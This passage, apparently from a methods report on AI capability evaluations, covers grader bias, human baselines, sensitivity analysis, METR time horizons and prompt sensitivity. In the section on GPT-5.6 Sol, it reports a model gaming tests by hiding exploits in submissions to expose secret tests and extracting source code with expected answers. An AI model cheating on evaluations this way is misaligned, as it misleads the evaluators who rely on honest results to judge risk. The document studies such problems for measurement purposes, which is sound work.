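The system card stated that the questions were single-select. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have explained a departure from it. An auditor checking such a comparison now needs to know the format, the number of options and the scoring rule. Testing both models on the same questions in both formats would directly measure the effect of the format.

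### Human and automated graders

Open-ended answers need a grader. Averaging several experts' grades reduces random disagreement, but it can't remove a tendency they share, such as marking down correct answers that use unusual terms. Evaluators often report agreement with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha can be high even if every grader is too generous. A separate group of experts can reveal a bias that the original graders share by regrading the answers blind with the same rubric.

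Excluding responses can also shift a score. In the fictional STREAM report, the graders exclude 7% of responses because they can't reach consensus. If the model scored 50% on the remaining responses, its score on the full set could be between 46.5% and 53.5%. A reader can calculate this range only if the evaluators publish how many responses were excluded.

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers because expert time is expensive. OpenAI graded o3's long answers about biological threats with its earlier model o1-preview. OpenAI checked the grader's agreement with one biosecurity expert and revised the rubric in response, but published no figure for how closely they agreed. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise and favour models from their own family.

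The fictional STREAM report gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 between the automated grades and those of three experts, on a random 10% of responses. Spearman correlation compares how two graders rank the responses. If an automated grader gave every response ten points more than the experts did, the ranking would be the same and the correlation would be a perfect 1. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the automated grader's average score is higher or lower than the experts', or by how much.

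An invented example with right-or-wrong grading shows how large that gap can be. An automated grader accepts 54% of a model's 1,000 responses, and the threshold is 60%. The usual interval, 51% to 57%, is below the threshold. Experts then grade additional responses from the model until they have 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, and the evaluators run the automated grader on those 200. It accepts 85 of the correct responses and 5 of the incorrect ones. If θ is the true share of correct responses, the grader should accept 0.85θ + 0.05(1 − θ) of all responses. Setting this equal to 0.54 gives θ = 0.49/0.80, or about 61%.

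The table compares this strict grader with two others that would have given the same raw score.

| Automated grader | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Correlation with experts | Raw score | Corrected score | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.80 | 54% | 61% | 54% to 68% |
| Balanced | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 | 54% | 55% | 49% to 61% |
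| Lenient | 95 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.80 | 54% | 49% | 42% to 55% |

A reader who knew only the raw score and the correlation couldn't tell these three cases apart. Only the lenient grader's corrected interval lies entirely below the threshold.

The general formula comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated graders. Let p be the raw score, q₁ the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and q₀ the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. The corrected score is θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). If the test has n responses and the experts graded m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

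[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance, and the other two come from estimating the grader's error rates on a limited sample. Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment, which the table omits. For the strict grader, the margin grows from ±3.1 to ±6.9 points. Even with unlimited test responses, it would still be ±5.7 points, so narrowing it further would require more expert grading.

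The direction of the bias also depends on the true score, because the lower the score, the more incorrect answers there are to wrongly accept and the fewer correct ones to wrongly reject. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above it.

The correction can fail if the grader makes different errors on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a grader's quality by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On one set of biology questions, the same automated grader scored 0.18 on answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from another. Evaluators who measure error rates on one model and apply them to both can confidently rank the models in the wrong order, as happened in one of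 Fiedler's comparisons. The correction also divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so when this value is close to zero, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected score.

In Fiedler's simulations, another method, PPI++, was more stable. Its simplest version subtracts the average difference between automated and expert grades from the automated score, and it also works for partial credit. The expert-graded responses must come from the model under test. In the fictional STREAM report, the 192 expert-graded responses would have been enough to estimate the average difference and its standard error. For right-or-wrong grading, an evaluator needs to publish only four counts for each model (correct and incorrect responses, each accepted or rejected) and how the sample was chosen. An outsider can then recompute the correction without seeing any hazardous answers, but would need the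 responses to check the experts' grades.

### Human comparison groups

A claim that a model outperforms experts depends on the experts' score as well as the model's. Testing few people makes the human score noisy, and choosing unrepresentative people or giving them a different test from the model's can make it too high or too low. OpenAI had 19 PhD scientists answer its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus score was 54%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the consensus, but one version of o3 with web browsing scored at least as high as the median. Whether that version matched the experts therefore depends on which of the two scores is used. If the scientists' individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the median would have a standard error of about four points.

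Human and model scores may come from different test formats. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its virology test. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the chart, but noted that the experts had taken the harder multiple-response version and the model the multiple-choice one. This makes the model look better compared with the experts than it would if both had taken the same version.

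Experts may also answer only some of the questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report, states that 31% accuracy exceeds the median expert score on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Each expert answered only questions chosen to suit their field. They would probably score lower on the whole test, so comparing their median with a model's score on all the questions favours the humans. Scoring the model on the same questions as each expert removes this mismatch, but scores on short tests are still noisy. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio placed the model in the 100th percentile of experts on a test of rare biological knowledge, although one expert who had answered only two questions scored higher.

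Human judgement can also serve as a baseline for grading. In the coding study, METR asked maintainers to review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote them. The maintainers approved 68%. METR rescaled the AI results to allow for this strictness, which reduced the gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 points. METR states that its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a 95% Wilson interval of about 54% to 80%. Readers can calculate that range because METR published the number of changes reviewed. To check an expert baseline in the same way, an auditor would need to know how many people took part, how the evaluators recruited them, which questions each person answered, and how widely their scores varied.

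### Differences between the tested and released model

Developers often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is complete. The released model may be more capable, in which case the checkpoint's score is too low. Safeguards can also lower a score by making the model refuse. To avoid this, developers test "helpful-only" versions, which they train to answer even unsafe requests. That training can also reduce performance. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Which version scores higher is therefore uncertain until someone runs both on the same test.

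SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 checkpoints in April 2026 with the content filters on OpenAI's service switched off. The later checkpoint refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Evaluators can count refusals as wrong answers or leave them out. If a model refuses 35% of questions and gets 66% of the rest right, it scores 43% under the first rule and 66% under the second. Without refusals, it could score anywhere from 43% to 78%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have answered correctly.

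Some refusals also contain useful answers. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoint declined the request on several protein-design tasks and then gave information that earned points. Discarding those runs, or automatically scoring them as zero, would understate how much help the model gave.

An auditor needs to know exactly which version was tested, which safeguards were active, and, for each question, the result and whether the model refused. The public can usually test the released model but not the checkpoint, so outsiders can estimate the difference between the two only if the developer publishes both versions' scores on the same test or gives an auditor access to the checkpoint.

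## Sensitivity analysis

Evaluators make many choices that other competent evaluators would make differently, such as whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer. A sensitivity analysis recomputes the result or reruns the evaluation under other defensible choices to measure how much the result changes. A confidence interval keeps those choices fixed and covers only the variation that new data would bring.

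Sensitivity analysis differs from ablation, in which testers remove or change one component of the test setup, such as the model's web browser, and rerun the test to learn how much that component contributes. Testers needn't believe that the altered setup is a good test, but they could have defended each alternative in a sensitivity analysis as their main analysis. Some alternatives, including other prompts, tools and computing budgets, require new runs. A different scoring rule or statistical model needs only the existing data, so an outsider who has the data can try it too.

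### Varying choices separately and together

The simplest method is to change one choice at a time, restoring it before changing the next. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly, refuses 20, and gives 16 other answers that the graders disagree on. The evaluators count refusals and disputed answers as wrong and report 50%, with a 95% interval of 43% to 57%. Leaving out the refusals gives 100 of 180, or 56%. Accepting the disputed answers gives 116 of 200, or 58%. Neither change alone raises the score to a 60% threshold, but making both gives 116 of 180, or 64%.

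Varying all the choices together reveals combinations that varying one at a time would miss, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three options for each of five choices, there are ten alternatives to try one at a time and 243 combinations. A computer can easily recalculate the result 243 times, but if every combination needs new test runs, the evaluators have to select a few.

Selecting which variations to run and report can mislead readers. The evaluators in the example could publish the first two variations, omit the third, and truthfully write that the score stayed below the threshold under both alternatives. They could also vary only choices that hardly matter. Even a complete set of variations doesn't give a probability. If 19 of 20 analyses produce a score below a threshold, that doesn't make it 95% likely that the model is below it, because the analyses aren't a random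 sample and many may differ only slightly.

An auditor therefore needs a list of the choices the evaluators considered, including any they didn't test, and the result under each one they did. Registering the list before the results are known, as in Hong and colleagues' plan for their uplift trial, makes omissions easier to spot. The auditor also needs the data, to try alternatives the evaluators didn't think of or didn't want to show. In the example, the counts of correct, refused and disputed answers are enough. More complicated analyses require item-level results and code.

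### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures general autonomy, using tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses it when judging risk. For example, METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated AI research and rogue replication (a model copying itself and operating outside human control). It supported this judgement with a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

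METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. METR then runs each AI model several times on each task, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

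Next, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of completing it is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each AI model, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

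The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts that the model completes 98% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 70-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it includes none at the lengths where the curve predicts that the model almost always fails.

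To compute the confidence interval, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve to each new dataset. The interval therefore covers variation from the choice of tasks as well as from reruns. METR keeps the form of the curve and the human times fixed throughout.

A model's fitted 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks. A steep curve would give those failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Replacing those failures with successes allows a steeper curve.

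### What moved METR's estimates

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too flat. Correcting this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The confidence intervals did not reflect the error, because resampling the tasks does not correct a faulty fit. METR fixed it by changing one setting from 10 to 100,000, so anyone with its code and data can reproduce the effect.

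Later that month, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examined defensible modelling choices rather than mistakes. It gives the most detail for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon and was therefore the most sensitive to these choices. Some figures in the table combine the effects of several changes. The estimate for a common slope alone is calculated from METR's percentages.

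| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Change from the standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | −30% |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| One slope and noise adjustment | 7 h 51 min | −34% |
| Private tasks and noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min | −55% |
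| All three changes | 5 h 36 min | −53% |

The common slope is one of about a dozen alternative curves that METR tried. Across these curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The common slope gave the most accurate predictions when METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it. Using the common slope lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon but raises its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to about 96. Whether this makes the model more or less concerning depends on whether a reader worries about reliable performance on medium-length tasks or occasional success on long ones.

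The adjustment for noise deals with errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

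Most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5% to 10% when METR used private tasks alone. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test AI research work and are all public. On one of them, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Training on the public solutions could explain this jump, but so could real skill at this kind of optimisation problem. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The sensitivity analysis identifies the tasks responsible for the drop but doesn't show which explanation is right.

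The table also shows that the effects of separate changes don't simply add up. If the common slope and the noise adjustment acted independently, together they would lower the horizon by about 56%. The actual reduction was 34%, because the noise makes much less difference to the fit with a common slope. Removing the public tasks and adjusting for noise together gave a lower estimate than either change alone. METR combined these changes only for Opus 4.6, so they may interact differently for other models.

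Two of METR's variations, dropping the family weights and dropping the shortest tasks, changed the results by less than 10%. If METR had published only those two, the horizon would have seemed far more stable. METR also listed changes it had not tried, such as allowing some tasks to be harder for AI models than their length suggests and accounting for people who failed a task. An auditor can use that list to decide what to test next.

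METR found that reasonable choices generally kept the estimates inside the published confidence intervals, but this is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. An alternative analysis also has sampling error. If the interval around its estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes were proportionally as wide, it would start at a little over two hours. The upper end matters more for a claim that a model is not too capable, and METR can't lower it much without longer tasks that the model fails.

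### Changes to the task suite

METR considers the choice of tasks in the suite the largest source of uncertainty. The confidence intervals include this uncertainty, often as a factor of two in each direction, but resampling can only draw on tasks already in the suite. When METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell. The new figures generally lay within the old intervals. An auditor comparing two horizons has to check that both come from the same suite.

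METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Such a limit can help an auditor more than a very wide interval because it identifies the values for which the method no longer works.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

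In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

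METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

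This choice changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 1.5 for the choice of curve in the March analysis. Both alternatives lie outside the standard rule's interval of 5 to 40 hours. A reader who saw only that interval and the estimate of 11.3 hours would have had no reason to suspect that treating the same attempts differently could give 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article, notes that the standard figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but that ranking depends on the rule for cheating.

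Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would not have solved the task, although it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting cheating as success assumes the model would have solved it. Discarding the attempts assumes the remaining ones are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is much of the reason the interval is so wide.

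Counting all the doubtful attempts as failures, and then as successes, would give firm lower and upper limits for a simple percentage. It may not do so for a fitted horizon, because extra successes can lower the horizon, as the experiment with Opus 4.6's short tasks showed. To find the horizon's lowest and highest possible values, an auditor would need to know which attempts involved cheating and refit the curve with different combinations of them counted as successes.

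Publishing all three figures lets readers choose the treatment that suits their question. Someone asking whether the model would deliver usable work might prefer to count cheating as failure, because an answer copied from a hidden test is no use to a client. The three figures are little help to someone asking how much the model could do if it followed the rules. All three depend on METR's detection of cheating, since an undetected cheat remains in the data as a success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. It did not publish the rate of cheating it found in GPT-5.6 Sol, or estimates under stricter or looser detection. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

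METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor checking the judgment has to examine those scores, because the time horizons are not enough to establish it.

### Outside re-analyses

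METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used them to reproduce the published chart for 26 AI models and then to test METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

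They also found that repeated attempts at a task carry less information than METR's fit assumes. The fit treats attempts as independent, in which case a model would pass or fail all its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. One of their two new statistical models allows for this dependence between attempts.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models predicted results on unseen task families better than a common-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. The estimates changed most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Those are older systems, so the changes matter little for decisions about current ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their estimates of each AI model's ability, without converting them to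 human time, the results almost matched METR's horizons. This suggests that METR's chart tracks the AI models' relative ability well, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate.

An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, used the results of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had estimated the model's horizon at 59 minutes, yet the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. At the time, the suite had very few tasks lasting one to four hours, so a handful of results had a large effect on the estimate.

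Outsiders can't do every check with the public data. The table that Nguyen and Fithian describe gives only one human time per task, so outsiders can't use it to repeat METR's estimate of how much individual people's times vary. About 85% of the tasks are private, so outsiders can't rerun most of the suite. The data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed end with Claude Mythos, in May 2026, so outsiders can't use them to recompute the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

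Re-analysis also can't supply tasks or people that METR never included. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, partly because a program can score them. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. To test how far that result depends on the judges, an auditor would need the designs and other experts to grade them.

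## The choice of prompt

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. On a question benchmark, it contains the question and instructions for answering, sometimes worked examples, and often a system prompt, which gives standing instructions for the whole session. Testers can write all of this in many ways without changing the task, and they can rerun the test with some of the alternatives, as in any sensitivity analysis. But a prompt has too many defensible alternatives to list, unlike a scoring rule, which usually has only a few.

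### Why wording and format change a score

A language model computes its answer from the exact sequence of tokens in the prompt, so two prompts with the same meaning but different wording can produce different answers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses this effect by treating the model as a mathematical function and using a Taylor expansion to approximate how much its output changes when its input changes slightly.

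Some of the effect comes from scoring, because a program has to find the answer in a response before marking it. If a layout leads the model to reply in a form the program can't read, a correct answer scores zero. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers four models, seven tasks and five families of prompt layout, with 140,000 responses. It found that differences in how often the program could read the answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between layouts. An auditor who has the responses can check for this by counting the ones the program couldn't read and grading them by hand.

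Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem about the total thickness of four books. The open-weight model Phi-4 solved it in the original wording, in a very polite wording and in one addressed to an artist. When the problem was reworded as a string of questions, Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information to answer. A language model had checked that each rewording left the correct answer unchanged, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its checks with human judgement.

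The best-known figures on prompt sensitivity are old. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and separators. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was only 6.4. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, with 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing the instructions changed which models scored best. In the other, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

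### Experiments with newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the prompts in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scores within each kind of change, averaged over the six benchmarks.

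| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

No careful evaluator would choose a prompt full of typos, so the first row exaggerates the effect of a reasonable choice. Paraphrases are closer to what two competent teams might write independently. They hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 but moved GPT-5 by almost six points, so an auditor can't apply a figure measured on one model to another. GPT-5 might have been steadier with more reasoning, but when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

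Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the gaps include some chance variation between runs. Like Miller, they also split the variance of single answers into a part between questions and a part within questions, but they varied the prompt instead of repeating runs. In both commercial models, more than a quarter of the variance was within questions. The average can still change little, because a new wording can make some answers wrong and correct others. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several earlier experiments with the same pattern. A steady average therefore doesn't show that a model responds consistently to any particular hazardous question.

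Thakur and colleagues report much larger numbers, which are easy to misread. They gave eight open-weight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. On one set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% in the original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording. No single prompt produced the 38.2% score. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 wordings would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. The score for solving at least one wording can also mislead, because on a four-option test, a model that guessed independently each time would get at least one of 20 wordings right 99.7% of the time.

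### Evidence from dangerous-capability tests

Most of these experiments used ordinary benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, a wider category than dangerous-capability tests. It found that 89% used fixed, predefined data and that little work tested prompt variations. *EvalSafetyGap* describes prompt sensitivity in safety evaluation as "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

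*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that asking models to reason step by step did not substantially improve their scores over simply asking the question. It covers models released between November 2022 and April 2025, with ten runs per benchmark, and its benchmarks include the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. This comparison of two prompting styles does not show how much the wording matters within either one.

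For hacking, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) varied the material given to the model instead of the instructions in *Capture the Flags*. They took 16 challenges in which a model has to recover hidden text from a program, and made 23 variants of each that could be solved by the same method as the original. They ran 13 model configurations five times on all 24 versions of each challenge. The models solved 98.0% of the originals and 97.3% of the versions with renamed variables and functions. Inserting several kinds of useless code together reduced the rate to 64.0%, and renaming as well reduced it to 55.7%. When a separate program also scrambled the code, the rates fell to between 23% and 29%.

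The versions had the same solution but required different amounts of work. Running out of the 200,000-token budget caused 97.9% of the failures, so a larger budget might have raised the scores. Honarvar and colleagues also picked challenges that strong models could already solve, which left almost no room for a version to score higher than the original.

### Is there a population of prompts?

An evaluator might try five prompts and report the standard deviation of the five scores as the uncertainty due to the prompt. The argument against this method has three premises.

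1. A standard error describes how a result would vary over repeated draws from a population.
2. Nobody has agreed on the population of prompts for a capability test, or on how likely each prompt should be.
3. The evaluator therefore chose the five prompts and did not draw them from such a population.

The spread therefore describes those five prompts, not the uncertainty due to the choice of prompt in general. One team might ask a language model for five paraphrases and get scores from 55% to 57%. Another might write five prompts with different examples, layouts and roles, and get scores from 50% to 64%. Both teams could calculate their standard deviations correctly, but no one could tell from the data which one belongs in the model report.

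Benchmark questions have the same problem, since Miller's population of questions is also hypothetical, and this weakens intervals for new questions too. But experts can at least judge whether a question belongs to practical virology, and a test usually has many more questions than prompts. People seeking dangerous help also don't pick their wording at random, and they can keep rewording a request until something works.

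A stronger reply is that evaluators can define the missing population of prompts themselves. Before testing, they could combine four sets of instructions, five layouts, three system prompts and four orders for the answer options, which gives 240 prompts. If they draw 20 at random and the scores average 57% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average is 3/√20, or about 0.7 points. An auditor who randomly draws another 20 and uses the same questions should get an average within about 1.9 points of the first in 95% of cases. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* lists published methods for estimating how scores are distributed over prompt templates and how many prompts a stable estimate needs.

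A few prompts give a poor estimate of how much scores vary across the family. If scores in the family follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 3 points measured from five prompts is compatible with a true value from 1.8 to 8.6 points. With 20 prompts, the range is 2.3 to 4.4 points.

This reply works only for the family that the evaluators defined, and the definition can greatly change the result. Honarvar and colleagues' published solve rates average 87% over the 12 versions without the scrambling program and 56% over all 24. Both averages are correct, and they differ by 31 points because they include different versions. Registering the family in advance stops evaluators from choosing it after seeing the scores, but doesn't make it the right one. Evaluators can also test how sensitive their results are to the choice of family.

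Some claims are about a real population of users. If the claim is about what novices can achieve with a model, evaluators can recruit novices and let them write their own prompts, as they can in a human uplift trial. The variation between participants then includes differences in how they write prompts. The result applies to people like the participants and may understate what a practised user could get from the same model.

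### Variance that shrinks and choices that don't

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) separates these two problems. He treats questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random draws, whose effects shrink as evaluators average over more of them. He treats the temperature, the grading model and the scoring method as fixed choices, which evaluators should test with a sensitivity analysis instead.

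For a test with n questions, v prompts and K runs of each combination, his formula for the variance of the average score, without the terms for temperature and the choice of model, is

A/n + B/v + C/(nv) + D/(nvK).

A and D correspond to Miller's Q and R, the variance between questions and the variance between runs. B measures how much a prompt raises or lowers the scores on all questions together, and C measures how much a prompt's effect differs from question to question. B/v doesn't depend on the number of questions, so with a single prompt, all of B stays in the variance of the score however many questions the evaluators add.

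Suppose a model averages about 80% across prompts, and the choice of prompt shifts its overall score with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one prompt and 100 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is about ±8 points and contains the average over prompts 88% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to ±0.8 points and contains that average only 20% of the time. In Messing's simulation, which also varied the grading model and the temperature, coverage fell from 42% to 7% as the number of questions grew. Using three prompts and accounting for their variance held coverage at about 55%, and adding three graders raised it to about 85%.

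Wording had smaller effects in the paper's real tests. For safety classification, Messing had three language models judge 141 items, using five wordings of the judges' instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, while disagreement between the judges over particular items accounted for 44%. The 4% therefore describes how wording affects grading, not how the tested model responds to its prompt.

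In the test on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the tested model's own prompt varied, and its wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance. Even a share that small can matter. On a test where a model gets 80% right, the variance of a single answer is 0.16. If 0.5% of that came from shifts affecting every question alike, scores would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points between prompts, and adding questions would not reduce it. The effect was modest in Messing's MMLU simulations, where intervals from a single prompt still covered the reference value 91% to 93% of the time. Once the test had used all 200 available questions, spreading the same budget over several prompts roughly halved the estimate's error.

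Messing calls his figures for prompt wording a lower bound. He used five wordings, the original and four rephrasings by Claude, all with the same task and output format. His method also assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that no wording is systematically better than the others. That is reasonable for light paraphrases, but not when one prompt includes a worked solution or a developer has spent weeks improving it. The method therefore measures variation among similar prompts, and the choice between different kinds of prompt needs a separate check.

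### What the score is supposed to mean

Whether evaluators should average over prompts at all depends on what they mean by capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, start from the simplest model in educational testing. A person's score on a question is the true score plus a random error that averages to zero. For an AI model, they add a term for the wording:

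observed score = true score + effect of wording + random error,

with similar terms for settings such as temperature and for the surrounding conversation. If a benchmark contains each question in only one wording, no amount of data can separate the true score from the effect of that wording. Jo and Wilson separate them by assuming that the effect averages to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. That assumption in effect defines the true score as an average over natural wordings.

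Benchmarks don't sample those wordings. The same few people usually write all the questions, so their habits affect every item similarly. Generating paraphrases covers more of the possible wordings, but Jo and Wilson call the distribution of natural wordings "fundamentally unknowable" and regard the method of generating variants as a modelling decision. This agrees with the argument about populations. Messing's "larger phrasing space" is the same kind of object as Jo and Wilson's natural wordings, but they disagree about whether a handful of paraphrases can represent it.

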